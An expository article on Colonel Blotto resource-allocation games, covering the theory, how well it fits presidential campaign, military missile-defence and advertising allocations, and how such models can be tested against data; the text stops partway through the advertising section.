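# Colonel Blotto games in election campaigns, advertising and military allocation: the applied models and how well they fit observed behaviour

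## The Colonel Blotto game and how a model of it can be tested

In a Colonel Blotto game, two rivals simultaneously divide limited resources among several places, and each place goes to one of them depending on what both have put there. Émile Borel, a French mathematician, posed the problem in 1921, and Gross and Wagner gave it the colonel's name in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. Military analysts have since used the game to study where armies place forces, marketing researchers to study where firms advertise, and political scientists to study where presidential candidates campaign. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for control engineers, adds computer security and power grids to these applications.

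Each of these uses yields a prediction about who puts how much where, which can be compared with records such as advertising budgets and campaign trips. The comparison is difficult because the game's two main versions make opposite assumptions about how spending wins a place, yet often predict the same average amount for each place, and the average is the easiest figure to get from most records.

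### The classic game

Two sides compete over n contested places, called battlefields. Battlefield i has a value vᵢ, which is the same for both sides and known to both. Each side has a fixed budget to divide among the battlefields, X for the first side and Y for the second, and whatever it leaves unspent is worthless. The first side chooses amounts x₁, …, xₙ totalling at most X, and the second chooses amounts y₁, …, yₙ totalling at most Y, each without seeing the other's choice.

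A winning rule then turns the two amounts on each battlefield into a result. The classic game uses the highest-spender rule: whoever puts in more takes the whole value of the battlefield, however small the margin, and a tie splits it. The first side's payoff is therefore

v₁·h(x₁, y₁) + v₂·h(x₂, y₂) + … + vₙ·h(xₙ, yₙ),

where h(x, y) is 1 if x is greater than y, ½ if they are equal and 0 if x is smaller. The second side gets the rest of the total value, so one side's gain is always the other's loss.

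Suppose each side has 12 units and there are three battlefields of equal value. An even split of 4, 4, 4 loses to 6, 6, 0, which takes two of the three battlefields, but 6, 6, 0 loses to 0, 9, 3. A player can beat any fixed allocation by copying it, then taking all the units from the battlefield that has the most and dividing them between the other two, so that each gets some. The player then wins those two battlefields.

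A definite allocation like this is a pure strategy, and the example shows why the classic game usually has no equilibrium in pure strategies. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In equilibrium, two equal rivals must each win one and a half battlefields on average, but a side whose rival correctly guesses its allocation wins only one. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) explain in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that games with unequal budgets also have no pure-strategy equilibrium, unless the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire budget on every battlefield at once. In that case, the stronger side does so and wins every battlefield.

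A side can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, a random draw among several allocations. In the example, it can toss a coin and pick a number t at random between 0 and 4. On heads it plays t, 4 + t, 8 − 2t, and on tails it plays 4 + t, t, 8 − 2t. The total is always 12, and the amount on each battlefield is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. A rival who puts 3 units on a battlefield therefore wins it three times in eight, and one who puts 6 units there wins it six times in eight. The rival's 12 units win an average of 12/8, or 1.5, battlefields however they are divided, as long as no battlefield gets more than 8. Any units above 8 are wasted. Knowing the procedure doesn't help the rival, provided the coin toss and the number stay hidden.

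### Roberson's result for unequal budgets

For more than two battlefields and unequal budgets, the general solution had to wait until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found it for battlefields of equal value. Let X be the larger budget and Y the smaller. The main case covers three or more battlefields and a weaker side whose budget is more than 2/n of the stronger side's. (The original paper also admitted a budget of exactly 2/n; Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, moved that borderline case to the next theorem.) In equilibrium:

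- The stronger side's amount on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2X/n.
- The weaker side leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − Y/X, and otherwise draws from the same range.
- The weaker side wins, on average, a share Y/2X of the battlefields.

If two sides divide budgets of 100 and 50 units over ten battlefields, the stronger side puts between 0 and 20 units on each, 10 on average. The weaker side leaves each battlefield empty with probability one half and otherwise also puts in between 0 and 20 units, so it averages 5 per battlefield. The sides are evenly matched where the weaker side competes, so it wins half of those battlefields. That is a quarter of the total, or 2.5 battlefields on average.

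Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. Against the stronger side's random draws, the weaker side would do just as well by putting 5 units on every battlefield, since 5 beats a draw from 0 to 20 one time in four. But a rival that expected this could put 10 units on every battlefield and win all ten. The random gaps protect the weaker side from that response, though they give it no advantage against a rival who is already playing the equilibrium. Even an odd-looking allocation may therefore be a good reply to equilibrium play, so testing for randomisation requires many allocations by the same side.

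A weaker side with less than 2/n of the stronger side's resources concentrates its forces further. Under Roberson's corrected formulas, a side with 15 units against 100 over ten battlefields leaves each battlefield empty four times in five and wins about 6.7% of them, slightly less than the 7.5% given by Y/2X.

Real resources often come in whole units, such as divisions or candidate days. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, solved the whole-number game for a range of unequal budgets, including 50 units against 100 over ten battlefields. When resources are divisible, however, a whole-number model can be a poor approximation. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, construct a two-battlefield game in which an exact equilibrium on a grid of allocations, however fine the grid, lets one side gain a twelfth of the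 total value by choosing an allocation that is not on the grid.

### The lottery rule

Chance plays no part in the highest-spender rule. The main alternative is the lottery rule, under which a side's probability of winning a battlefield equals its share of the total spent there, x/(x + y), where x is its own spending and y is its opponent's. The fraction can also represent the share of the battlefield that the side wins. This interpretation fits a market that two brands divide better than a state that one candidate wins.

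The 100 against 50 example has a very different solution under the lottery rule, because neither side randomises. The stronger side puts 10 units on every battlefield and the weaker side puts 5. The weaker side therefore wins each battlefield with probability 5/15, or a third of them on average, compared with a quarter under the highest-spender rule.

An even spread is stable here because each extra unit on a battlefield adds less than the one before. If the weaker side moved one unit from one battlefield to another, its expected wins from the two would fall from 0.667 to 4/14 + 6/16, or 0.661. When battlefields differ in value, the solution is for each side to divide its budget in proportion to the values, as Lawrence Friedman proved in 1958 for firms dividing their advertising. Secrecy matters little in this version, since a side that sees its rival's proportional allocation can do no better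 than allocate proportionally too.

### Unequal values and General Lotto

Under the highest-spender rule, unequal values make the mathematics much harder, and most recent work uses a relaxed version called General Lotto. A side has to meet its budget only on average, so it may overspend on some draws if it underspends on others. That is unrealistic for an army with a fixed number of troops, but it lets the analyst treat each battlefield separately. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) introduced and solved the whole-number form.

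The solution has the same form as Roberson's. If a battlefield has a share s of the total value, the stronger side's spending there is uniform between 0 and 2sX. The weaker side again spends nothing there with probability 1 − Y/X and otherwise draws its spending from the same range. The weaker side's expected share of the total value is Y/2X, regardless of how many battlefields there are or how unequal their values are. Paarporn and Marden regard General Lotto as an accurate approximation to the classic game once there are about ten battlefields.

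The General Lotto spending patterns are also an equilibrium of the classic game when a side can link its separate draws so that they always add up to its budget. Bichler and Ghosh show that this is possible exactly when no battlefield carries more than Y/(2X) of the total value, where Y is the smaller budget and X the larger. With budgets of 50 and 100, for example, no battlefield can be worth more than a quarter of the total. For cases where the condition fails, Bichler and Ghosh provide the first efficient method for approximating an equilibrium with any budgets and any common values.

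In this solution, the stronger side spends sX on average and the weaker side spends sY. Both amounts are proportional to value, as they are under the lottery rule.

### Two objectives, and the Electoral College

So far, each side has tried to maximise the expected total value it wins, which is the sum objective. Under the majority objective, a side cares only about its chance of winning more than half of the total value. For example, winning an average of two and a half out of ten equally valued battlefields is worth something under the sum objective, but has no value in itself under the majority objective because a side needs six to win.

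Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, work out a small case under the lottery rule. Two sides with equal budgets contest five battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Under the sum objective, each side spends 3/7 of its budget (43%) on the large battlefield, matching its share of the total value. Under the majority objective, each spends 7/11 (64%) there. A side needs 4 of the 7 points to win, which means either the large battlefield and at least one small one, or all four small ones. The four small battlefields have 16 possible outcomes, and the large one decides the contest in 14 of them, all except a clean sweep by either side. Each small battlefield is decisive in only 2 of the 16 possible outcomes of the other four. The budget shares are proportional to these counts, so the large battlefield gets 14/(14 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 7/11. With unequal budgets and five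 or more battlefields, the shares generally depart from this proportion.

The majority objective is mostly unsolved under the highest-spender rule. According to Paarporn and Marden, analytical solutions exist only for three battlefields. That case is easy when budgets and values are equal. If both sides spend everything, neither can lose all three battlefields, so each wins one or two. Maximising the expected number of wins is therefore equivalent to maximising the chance of a majority, and the coin-toss strategy above works for both.

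The majority objective matters because of how the United States elects its president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026) sets out the rules. Voters in each state choose as many electors as the state has senators and representatives in Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. That makes 538 electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 to win. For 2024 and 2028, the states range from 3 votes to California's 54. In 48 states, the candidate with the most popular votes gets all the state's electoral votes. Maine and Nebraska give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. If nobody reaches 270, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state delegation.

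A presidential campaign looks like a Blotto game with about fifty battlefields of known and very unequal value. An interstate compact may change the rules. Its member states would give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once they together held 270. Members held 222 as of the June 2026 update to the campaign's own site (National Popular Vote, 2015). Rakich (2026), in *The Electoral College could be irrelevant as soon as the 2028 election*, names five states (Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) whose entry could bring the compact into force by 2028 if it survives challenges in court. A vote gained in any state would then count the same, so states would no longer be separate battlefields.

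### Six assumptions and the data that would count against them

An applied Blotto model combines several assumptions, and a poor fit alone does not show which of them has failed. It helps to examine them separately.

1. *The budget is fixed and worthless if unspent.* Money left over at the end counts against this, and so does a total that grows when the contest tightens. A sharper test is to watch what happens when a new battlefield opens. Under a binding budget, the resources for it must come from the others. If each unit simply has a price and no ceiling applies, Kovenock and Roberson show that a side with the sum objective can treat every battlefield as a separate contest, so the others should not change. A failure here may do limited damage. When leftover resources keep some value, the effective budgets shrink, but the pattern of random allocation survives as long as the two budgets are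 not too far apart.

2. *Both sides choose at once and in secret.* Dated records can contradict this. If one side's spending in a place regularly follows the other's of the week before, the sides are reacting to each other. How much that matters depends on the winning rule. Under the highest-spender rule, a side that sees its equal's allocation first can take two battlefields out of three. Under the lottery rule with the sum objective it gains nothing.

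3. *Both sides know the values and agree on them.* Electoral votes are public, so for campaigns the assumption looks safe, but a state's votes are a poor guide to what an extra visit there can achieve. If both candidates ignore a large state that one of them is certain to carry, the model has the wrong values or lacks a head start. Paarporn and Marden describe a version with head starts, in which one side wins battlefield i whenever its spending plus a fixed advantage pᵢ at least matches the rival's. Planning documents in which the two sides rank the battlefields differently would be more direct evidence against common values.

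4. *The winning rule is the right one.* Results speak to this most directly. Every battlefield that the lower spender wins counts against the highest-spender rule, at least in its pure form. Analysts can also let the data choose within a family of rules, xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). With r = 1 this is the lottery rule, and as r grows it approaches the highest-spender rule. A side that outspends its rival by two to one wins 67% of the time at r = 1 and 94% at r = 4. Empty battlefields are informative too. Under the plain lottery rule neither side leaves any valuable battlefield empty. Under the highest-spender rule the weaker side does, but the gaps move about at random. If the same places stay empty year after year, neither rule fits without some addition.

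5. *The objective is the right one.* To separate the two objectives, the battlefields must differ in value. If all are equal and the budgets are equal too, an even split under the lottery rule is consistent with both. Extra weight on large battlefields, beyond their share of the value, is the mark of the majority objective in the five-battlefield example. So is attention to places likely to decide the overall result, at the expense of places that merely add to the total. A side that keeps piling up battlefields after its majority is secure is behaving as if it had the sum objective.

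6. *The sides randomise.* Only the highest-spender version needs this. The evidence against it would be a long series of allocations by the same side that an observer could have predicted from the earlier ones. Such series are easy to collect in a laboratory and scarce outside it, since presidential elections come once in four years. The opposite mistake is also possible. Scatter that looks random to a researcher may be a campaign's response to private polls that the researcher has never seen.

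### Why a close correlation proves little

If a plot of spending against value is close to a straight line, more than one model could explain it. The lottery rule with the sum objective implies such a line. The classic game also implies one, for averages over many plays, whenever the largest battlefield is small enough for the General Lotto solution to apply. This condition is easy to meet in a presidential election. California, the largest state, holds 10% of the electoral votes, so under the sum objective any campaign with at least about a fifth of its rival's budget would meet it. A firm that sets its advertising in each area at a fixed percentage of sales will also produce much the same line, without considering its competitors at all.

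Correlations are also poor at distinguishing between allocation rules. Under Brams and Davis's 3/2's rule, candidates allocate resources in proportion to electoral votes raised to the power 3/2. California, with 54 votes, then gets about 76 times the resources of a state with 3 votes, compared with 18 times under a proportional rule. Yet for four states with 3, 10, 20 and 54 votes, the two sets of allocations have a correlation of 0.99. To choose between the rules, a researcher has to estimate the exponent.

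The spread around the average is much better for telling the two winning rules apart. In the 100 against 50 example, the lottery rule implies that the two sides put 10 and 5 units on every battlefield, every time. Under the highest-spender rule, the stronger side's amounts still average 10 but have a standard deviation of 5.8. The weaker side's amounts still average 5 but have a standard deviation of 6.5, and half of them are zero. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2009) imposed each rule in turn in the laboratory to see whether the zeros appeared.

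## Military allocation, from Borel's game to missile defence and security (1921 to the present)

Borel's 1921 problem was the simplest version of the game, with equal budgets and three battlefields of equal value. Paarporn and Marden note that he worked out random strategies for it several years before John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the general result on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The next large advance came almost three decades later, in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* by Gross and Wagner (1950), a memorandum from RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force.

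Colonel Blotto is older than the memorandum by Gross and Wagner, who often get the credit for the game's name. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, trace him through a 1949 paper by John Tukey to a 1933 puzzle book by Hubert Phillips. In the puzzle, Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses. He knows that three enemy units hold them, but not where those units are. Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the colonel's first appearance to 1924.

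### A random point on a hemisphere

In the RAND version, Blotto and an enemy attack a set of hills at the same moment, each in full force. The hills may differ in value, and each side can divide its force as finely as it likes. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with any forces, for three hills with equal forces, and for more than three hills when the hills as well as the forces are equal. Their method for three hills is geometric:

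1. Draw a triangle whose sides are as long as the three hills are valuable.
2. Draw the circle that touches all three sides from the inside, and set a hemisphere on it like a dome.
3. Pick a random point on the dome, with equal areas equally likely, and drop it straight down into the triangle.
4. Join the dropped point to the three corners. This cuts the triangle into three smaller ones, each resting on one side.
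5. Send each hill the same share of the army as its small triangle has of the total area.

Suppose the hills are worth 3, 4 and 5 points and Blotto has 12 units. The triangle's area is 6. If the point lands at the centre of the circle, the small triangles have areas of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and Blotto sends 3, 4 and 5 units. If it lands on the edge of the circle, as far as possible from the side of length 3, the areas are 3, 2 and 1. Blotto then sends 6 units to the least valuable hill, 4 to the middle one and 2 to the most valuable.

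The method needs a hemisphere because parallel slices of a sphere with equal thickness contain equal areas of the sphere's surface. The point's distance from any side of the triangle is therefore equally likely to be anything from zero to the diameter of the circle. So the force on each hill is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the hill's proportional share, here 0 to 6, 0 to 8 and 0 to 10 units.

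An enemy who puts y units on the first hill takes its 3 points with probability y/6, for an average gain of y/2. The average gain is also y/2 on the second hill (4 × y/8) and the third (5 × y/10). Each enemy unit earns at most half a point on average, so the enemy's 12 units can't average more than 6 of the 12 points.

A commander should make the average force on each hill proportional to its value, and vary the actual force from zero to twice that average. But if one hill is worth at least as much as the other two together, no proper triangle exists, and both commanders should send everything to that hill.

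The solution for two hills shows how much extra troops help. Suppose that Blotto has 12 units, the enemy has 9, and the hills are equally valuable. Blotto is certain of at least one hill. He takes both if he outnumbers the enemy on the first hill by less than 3 units, because he then outnumbers them on the second as well. One solution is to put 1, 4, 7 or 10 units on the first hill, with equal chances, and the rest on the second. Apart from ties, exactly one of these four choices takes both hills, whatever the enemy does. With a third more troops than the enemy, Blotto therefore has a one in four chance of taking both hills and wins 1.25 hills on average.

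Gross and Wagner describe two solutions besides the hemisphere for three equal hills. One is a random draw over a hexagon, in which nearly even splits are the least likely. The other starts with the throw of a die to choose among six smaller hexagons. All three solutions give the same spread of forces on each hill, and Gross and Wagner believed but could not prove that every solution for three equal hills does. The theory therefore predicts the spread of forces on each hill, but not how a player combines large forces with small ones.

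### Interceptors assigned in advance

Military analysts continued to work on such games through the 1950s. Blackett (1954), in *Some blotto games*, applied them to interdiction, in which commanders must divide their forces before they have a clear picture of the enemy's deployment. Blackett (1958), in *Pure strategy solutions of blotto games*, gave simple tests of whether a single fixed allocation can solve a game, and reported that various solutions in the classified literature failed them. Defence analysts were evidently using Blotto games in secret studies, although this doesn't show that any commander followed the results. Beale and Heselden (1962), in *An approximate method of solving Blotto games*, were thinking particularly of initial strikes. They approximated the solution using a new game about the average force on each battlefield.

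The largest application is the allocation of missiles and interceptors. *Survey of Investigations into the Missile Allocation Problem* (Chow, 1985) summarises Eckler and Burr's 1972 monograph on the subject, which cites 138 works. The battlefields are targets such as missile silos, and the two budgets are a stock of attacking missiles and a stock of interceptors. In the basic model, every weapon works perfectly and each interceptor stops one missile. A target survives if it has at least as many interceptors as there are missiles aimed at it. This is the Blotto rule that the higher spender wins each battlefield, with ties going to the defender.

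A defence is "preallocated" if the defender assigns each interceptor to a particular target before the attack, and "preferential" if some targets get more protection than others, even when all are equally valuable. In *Preferential Strategies*, a report for the Air Force, Matheson (1966) formulated solutions for any whole numbers of targets and weapons, and found that a preferential defence generally does better than a uniform one.

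A small case shows why. An attacker has six missiles to fire at three equally valuable silos, and the defender has three interceptors. Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size*, set out general formulas from an earlier analysis by Strauch, and in this case they lead to the following strategies:

- The attacker sends one missile to one silo, two to another and three to the third, in random order.
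- The defender tosses a coin. On heads, all three interceptors go to one silo chosen at random. On tails, two go to one silo and one to another, again at random.

Against this attack, each interceptor adds 1/3 to the chance of saving the silo it guards, so three interceptors save one silo on average. The attacker can't improve on that result. Against this defence, one missile has a 1/2 chance of destroying a silo, two have a 2/3 chance, three have a 5/6 chance, and four are certain to destroy it. Attacks of 2, 2, 2 and 4, 1, 1 therefore both destroy two silos on average. An attack that leaves a silo alone destroys fewer.

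In general, if there are μ missiles and ν interceptors per target, where both are whole numbers and μ is larger, a share ν/(2μ − 1) of the targets survives. In this example, the share is a third. In the classic game, Roberson's result would give the weaker side two ninths. The defender does better here because weapons come in whole units, which makes ties common, and the defender wins every tie.

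Now suppose that the attacker can see where the interceptors are. It needs one more missile at each silo than the number of interceptors defending it, which makes 3 + 3 = 6 missiles in total. The attacker has six, so it can destroy all three silos however the defender arranges the interceptors. Secrecy therefore saves the defender one silo. The attacker does not need secrecy in this case, because it can send two missiles to each silo, and even a defender who saw the attack and responded could save only one silo with three interceptors.

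### What secrecy and good estimates are worth

Matheson's larger example has 480 targets, 600 missiles and 600 interceptors. The defender should leave 140 targets undefended and assign one interceptor each to another 140, two each to another 140, and three each to the remaining 60. The expected loss is 175 targets. The table compares this plan with a defence that is as even as whole numbers allow, and shows what happens if the attacker sees the assignment. The other three figures come from applying the same rules and assuming the attacker's best reply.

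| Defence of 480 targets | Expected loss if the attacker knows only the overall pattern | Loss if the attacker sees every assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Matheson's uneven plan | 175 | 340 |
| 360 targets with one interceptor, 120 with two | 225 | 300 |

The uneven plan is better if the attacker doesn't know it and worse if the attacker does. According to Chow's summary, Eckler and Burr found more generally that a defender should give identical targets equal numbers of interceptors if the attacker moves last and sees the defence.

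In one problem in the monograph, the defender hides a single real target among dummies, and the attacker must guess where to fire. When missiles outnumber interceptors, the solution is the General Lotto pattern, in which the defender leaves some sites empty at random. Missile analysts knew this pattern by 1972, long before economists took it up.

The defender also needs a good estimate of the size of the attack. Bracken and colleagues modelled an attack on 1,000 targets defended by 3,000 interceptors. A defender who expects no more than 3,000 missiles should assign the interceptors so that each target is equally likely to have any number from 0 to 6. An attacker who knows this plan and has 7,000 missiles can send seven to every target and destroy them all. If the defender had expected 7,000 missiles, an average of 231 targets would have survived.

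Overestimating the attack can also increase losses. A defender who expects 9,000 missiles should leave two thirds of the targets undefended and put up to 17 interceptors at each of the others. If only 1,000 missiles come and the attacker knows the plan, it can fire one at each target and destroy about 667. The best plan for 1,000 missiles would have limited the loss to about 143. The harm from a wrong estimate depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the defender's plan. If it doesn't, and plays its own equilibrium strategy, a defender who underestimated the attack loses no more targets than if the estimate had been right.

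Bracken, Brooks and Falk (1987), in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, avoid the estimate. They look for a defence that does well over a wide range of attack sizes, though it may not be the best for any one of them. The attacker in their model knows the defender is using such a strategy and chooses the number of missiles accordingly.

Croucher (1975), in *Application of the fundamental theorem of games to an example*, changes the winning rule instead. In the version that Chow gives, an attack with r warheads on a target of value v with d interceptors does an expected damage of

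v·(1 − e^(−ar))·e^(−bd),

where a and b measure how effective the warheads and interceptors are. Each extra warhead or interceptor changes the result by less than the one before. As under the lottery rule, definite allocations are then an equilibrium, and neither side needs to hide its plan.

In the solution, both sides ignore the least valuable targets, only the attacker commits weapons to those in the middle, and both sides commit weapons to the most valuable. If the defended targets are equally vulnerable, the attacker sends the same number of warheads to each, whatever its value. The number of interceptors the defender assigns to a target rises with the logarithm of its value, so each doubling of value adds the same number. The expected loss is then the same at every defended target. With the same weapons and targets, this damage formula leads to a very different allocation from Matheson's.

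### A defender who moves first

A defender cannot always hide how it has assigned its forces. An attacker can watch the guards at an airport or embassy for months before choosing a target. Robert Powell's 2009 paper on allocating defensive resources before an attack, which Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2026) cite in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, analyses this case. It drops the Blotto assumptions of simultaneous moves and common values, so the defender moves first and the two sides may value the sites differently.

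In this example, an attacker strikes one of three sites, which would yield 10, 6 or 2 points if unguarded. The defender has 6 units, each of which lowers the attacker's expected gain by one point at the site where it is placed. Dividing the units in proportion to value would put 3.3 on the first site and leave the attacker an expected gain of 6.7 there. The defender does better by putting 5 units on the first site, 1 on the second and none on the third, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of 5 points at either of the first two sites and 2 at the third.

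The defender should thus keep lowering the value of the attacker's best option until another site becomes equally attractive, then lower both together. Leaving gaps at random would be a mistake, since the attacker would see and exploit them. The defender should use the attacker's valuations of the sites, because the attacker chooses the target. The third site is safe enough without guards because it is a poor target.

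Missile planners had a version of this idea, which Chow calls Prim-Read deployments after the two men who developed them. The attacker sees the defence, but the defender doesn't know how many missiles will come, so the defender tries to limit the damage per missile. If all weapons work perfectly and the limit is one point of damage per missile, a city worth 10 points gets 9 interceptors, one worth 4 gets 3, and one worth 1 gets none. Destroying the first city then takes 10 missiles, and no attack of any size can average more than one point per missile. Like Powell's defender, this one uses a fixed allocation and leaves the least valuable targets undefended. The defender doesn't need to estimate the size of the attack, but must accept whatever total loss a large one causes.

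### Supply lines, radars and other connected targets

The sum objective treats each target as a separate prize, which makes little sense for a supply line that is useless if the enemy cuts it anywhere. Kovenock and Roberson call the defender's aim a "weakest-link" objective, since the defender must hold every target. The attacker has a "best-shot" objective and needs only one. They give counterterrorism as an example, because a single successful attack may be enough to cause a spectacular event.

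The difference can be large, and a commander who judged a defence by the share of links held could badly misread the danger. Suppose that a defender with 40 units faces an attacker with 10 over a supply line with ten links, under the highest-spender rule. With the sum objective, the defender would lose an average of 1.25 links. But if one cut stops the supplies, the attacker can put all 10 units on a randomly chosen link. The defender can match that on at most four links, so the attacker cuts the line at least six times in ten. To be certain of keeping it open, the defender would need 10 units on every link, or 100 in all.

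Redundancy helps the defender in the opposite way. Chow describes a defence system with several identical radars, any one of which can keep it running. If the defender can allot interceptors during the attack, it should choose one radar at random and protect it for as long as the interceptors last. The attacker doesn't know which radar is protected, so it has to attack them all.

Grometstein and Shoham work out a case in which two targets depend on each other. Colonel Richard attacks a coastal base whose interceptors rely on a single radar. He first fires some of his missiles at the radar, then the rest at the base. If the radar is destroyed, every missile fired at the base gets through. If it survives, each interceptor left at the base stops one missile. Richard scores only for missiles that reach the base, so the radar has no value in itself.

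With two missiles against two interceptors, each side should assign either none or one of its weapons to the radar, with equal probability, and the rest to the base. If both choose none, the interceptors stop both missiles. If both choose one, the radar survives and the remaining interceptor stops the remaining missile. In the other two cases one missile gets through, either because the radar is destroyed or because only one interceptor is left at the base to face two missiles. On average, half a missile gets through.

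When both sides have the same large number of weapons, about 37% of the missiles reach the base. The defender assigns 37% of the interceptors to the radar on average, and the attacker aims 26% of the missiles at it. If the radar were invulnerable, the defender could stop every missile with equal stocks. A model that assigned interceptors in proportion to each target's own value would give the radar none, leaving it undefended against Colonel Richard's attack.

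### Games inside each battlefield

In the models described so far, the number of soldiers each side sends to a battlefield determines who wins there, or at least the odds. Afiouni and colleagues add a second stage, in which the two sides play a separate small game on each battlefield after dividing their soldiers. They choose tactics whose payoffs depend on how many soldiers each side has there. For instance, guards might choose which gates to watch while attackers choose which gate to try. More guards would improve the defenders' odds, but the choice of gate would still matter.

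If soldiers come in whole numbers and each side cares about the total result across all battlefields, an equilibrium always exists. Both sides may have to randomise twice, first over where to send their soldiers and then over tactics. If the overall result is instead the expected result on the worst battlefield, an equilibrium may not exist when both sides allocate soldiers. When none exists, each side can still work out the best result it can guarantee itself, but the two guaranteed results differ, so whatever plans the sides choose, at least one of them would gain by switching.

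In some security settings, only the defender has forces to allocate. If those forces are divisible, payoffs change smoothly with their numbers, and the worst battlefield determines the result, there is an equilibrium in which the defender uses a fixed allocation and randomises only over tactics. For example, an agency could keep the same number of guards at each site and vary their patrols. Afiouni and colleagues point out that such plans can be easier to carry out where random staffing would be impractical. When the result is instead the sum of payoffs across battlefields, an equilibrium with a fixed allocation may not exist, even if only the defender allocates.

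This objective is similar to the weakest-link objective, but not the same. The defender moves forces to the battlefield with the worst expected result until it is no longer the worst, much as Powell's defender reduces the appeal of the most attractive target. A supply officer, however, needs all the links to hold at once. Ten links that each hold 90% of the time have a worst expected result of 90%, but if they fail independently, the whole line stays open only 35% of the time.

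### Planning models and descriptions of what forces do

Analysts built these models mainly to work out what a side should do, and the advice can be sound even if no commander has ever followed it. Matheson assumes stocks of perfect weapons and calculates the best allocations, as do Bracken and colleagues. Neither compares the results with a real deployment. Afiouni and colleagues run numerical tests on artificial games, including one inspired by security work in which a defender divides ten units among three battlefields. The tests measure whether an algorithm reaches a solution and how fast, but don't cover how any agency has placed its guards.

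Paarporn and Marden see the same structure in Coast Guard patrols and the deployment of wildlife rangers against poachers. The resemblance is a good reason to try the game as a planning tool in those fields. Researchers would need records of how patrols and rangers were actually allocated to show that the game describes behaviour.

Secrecy makes data on real allocations hard to get. Blackett's remark about incorrect classified solutions shows that part of the work was secret from the start, and Chow's survey leaves out classified studies for lack of access. Defenders also have the most reason to hide the plans that would reveal a mixed strategy. The large nuclear attacks that missile defence models describe have never taken place, so a researcher could at most compare the defender's half of the solution with real deployments.

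A second difficulty is assigning values to the targets. Population may serve as a rough value for a city, but the value of a radar or a bridge depends on what relies on it. The model also needs a rule for who wins at each target, and Chow warns that analysts often fold a weapon's accuracy, reliability and availability into a single number that nobody can measure directly. A researcher with enough freedom to choose such numbers after the fact could make almost any deployment look optimal.

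Patrol rosters and security grants would probably provide better tests, because agencies make these decisions repeatedly and some of them leave public records. The models predict clearly different patterns in such data. If a defender hides its allocation and the side that spends more at a site wins it, coverage of a site should vary unpredictably from one period to the next. A defender who expects to be watched should keep coverage stable and concentrate it where an attacker would gain most. If the sites form a network, money should also go to sites with little value of their own, such as a substation on which several hospitals depend.

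Even then, a good fit could have another cause. A defender whom the attacker can observe does best by protecting equally valuable sites equally, but a legislature that wants every district to get the same grant would produce the same allocation. A researcher could tell the two apart by looking at what happens when new intelligence suggests that one site has become more attractive to attackers. A strategic defender would move money there from the other sites, while an equal-shares grant formula would leave the allocation unchanged.

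## Advertising across sales areas, from Friedman's models to brand data (1958 to the present)

Advertising spending is easier to observe than the placement of military interceptors, which armies hide, because firms advertise in public and research companies sell records of what they spend. Lawrence Friedman, who worked at M & M's Candies, brought the Blotto game into marketing. *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (Friedman, 1958) describes several theoretical models of how competitors might divide their advertising among areas and media. The models make different assumptions about how advertising affects sales.

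### Sharing an area's sales

The model that later writers took up uses the lottery rule, under which each firm's share of an area's sales equals its share of the advertising there. Two firms have budgets A and B. Area i has a sales potential Sᵢ, meaning the sales in that area that advertising can influence. If the firms spend aᵢ and bᵢ there, the first sells

Sᵢ·aᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ)

and the second sells the rest. In equilibrium, both firms divide their budgets in proportion to sales potential. Kawara (1986), in *広告費の最適配分* ("The optimal allocation of advertising expenditure"), an article in the bulletin of the Operations Research Society of Japan, works through the mathematics:

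1. One more unit of spending in area i raises the first firm's sales by Sᵢ·bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ)².
2. At the best allocation this gain is the same in every area, since otherwise the firm could move money to where it earns more.
3. The two firms' combined spending in each area, aᵢ + bᵢ, must therefore be proportional to the square root of Sᵢ·bᵢ.
4. If the rival has made bᵢ proportional to Sᵢ, that square root is proportional to Sᵢ as well. Combined spending is then proportional to potential, and so is the first firm's part of it.

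The same reasoning applies to the second firm, so neither gains by changing alone. The first firm gets A/(A + B) of total sales.

Suppose two areas have sales potentials of 75 and 25, and each of two firms has a budget of 100. If both firms spend 75 in the first area and 25 in the second, each sells 50. If one splits its budget evenly instead, the other sells 53.3 by staying at 75 and 25. The best reply to the even split is 76.8 and 23.2, but it adds less than 0.02 to those sales, so a firm that allocates in proportion to potential has very little to gain from studying its competitor.

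Kawara recommends the proportional plan mainly because it is safe. Another plan might do better against a rival that responded clumsily, but a rival that learned of the plan in time could exploit it. Kawara doesn't consider this caution excessive, because competing companies watch each other constantly.

The advice changes if the firm that spends more in an area wins all its sales. With the same two areas and equal budgets, both firms should spend everything in the larger area, because losing it would forfeit more sales than winning the smaller one could gain. With many small areas, they should randomise as in the classic game.

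### Areas where one brand sells more easily

Friedman's rule assumes that a dollar of advertising is equally effective for both firms. Uchiyama (1966) dropped that assumption in *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分* ("The optimal allocation of advertising expenditure when selling strength is considered"), and Kawara's article later summarised the result. Uchiyama defines a firm's selling strength in an area as the chance that consumers come across its product. To measure it, a firm surveys shops and multiplies the product's share of shelf space by the share of shops that stock it. A firm whose product has 30% of the shelf space and is stocked in 80% of the shops has a selling strength of 0.24.

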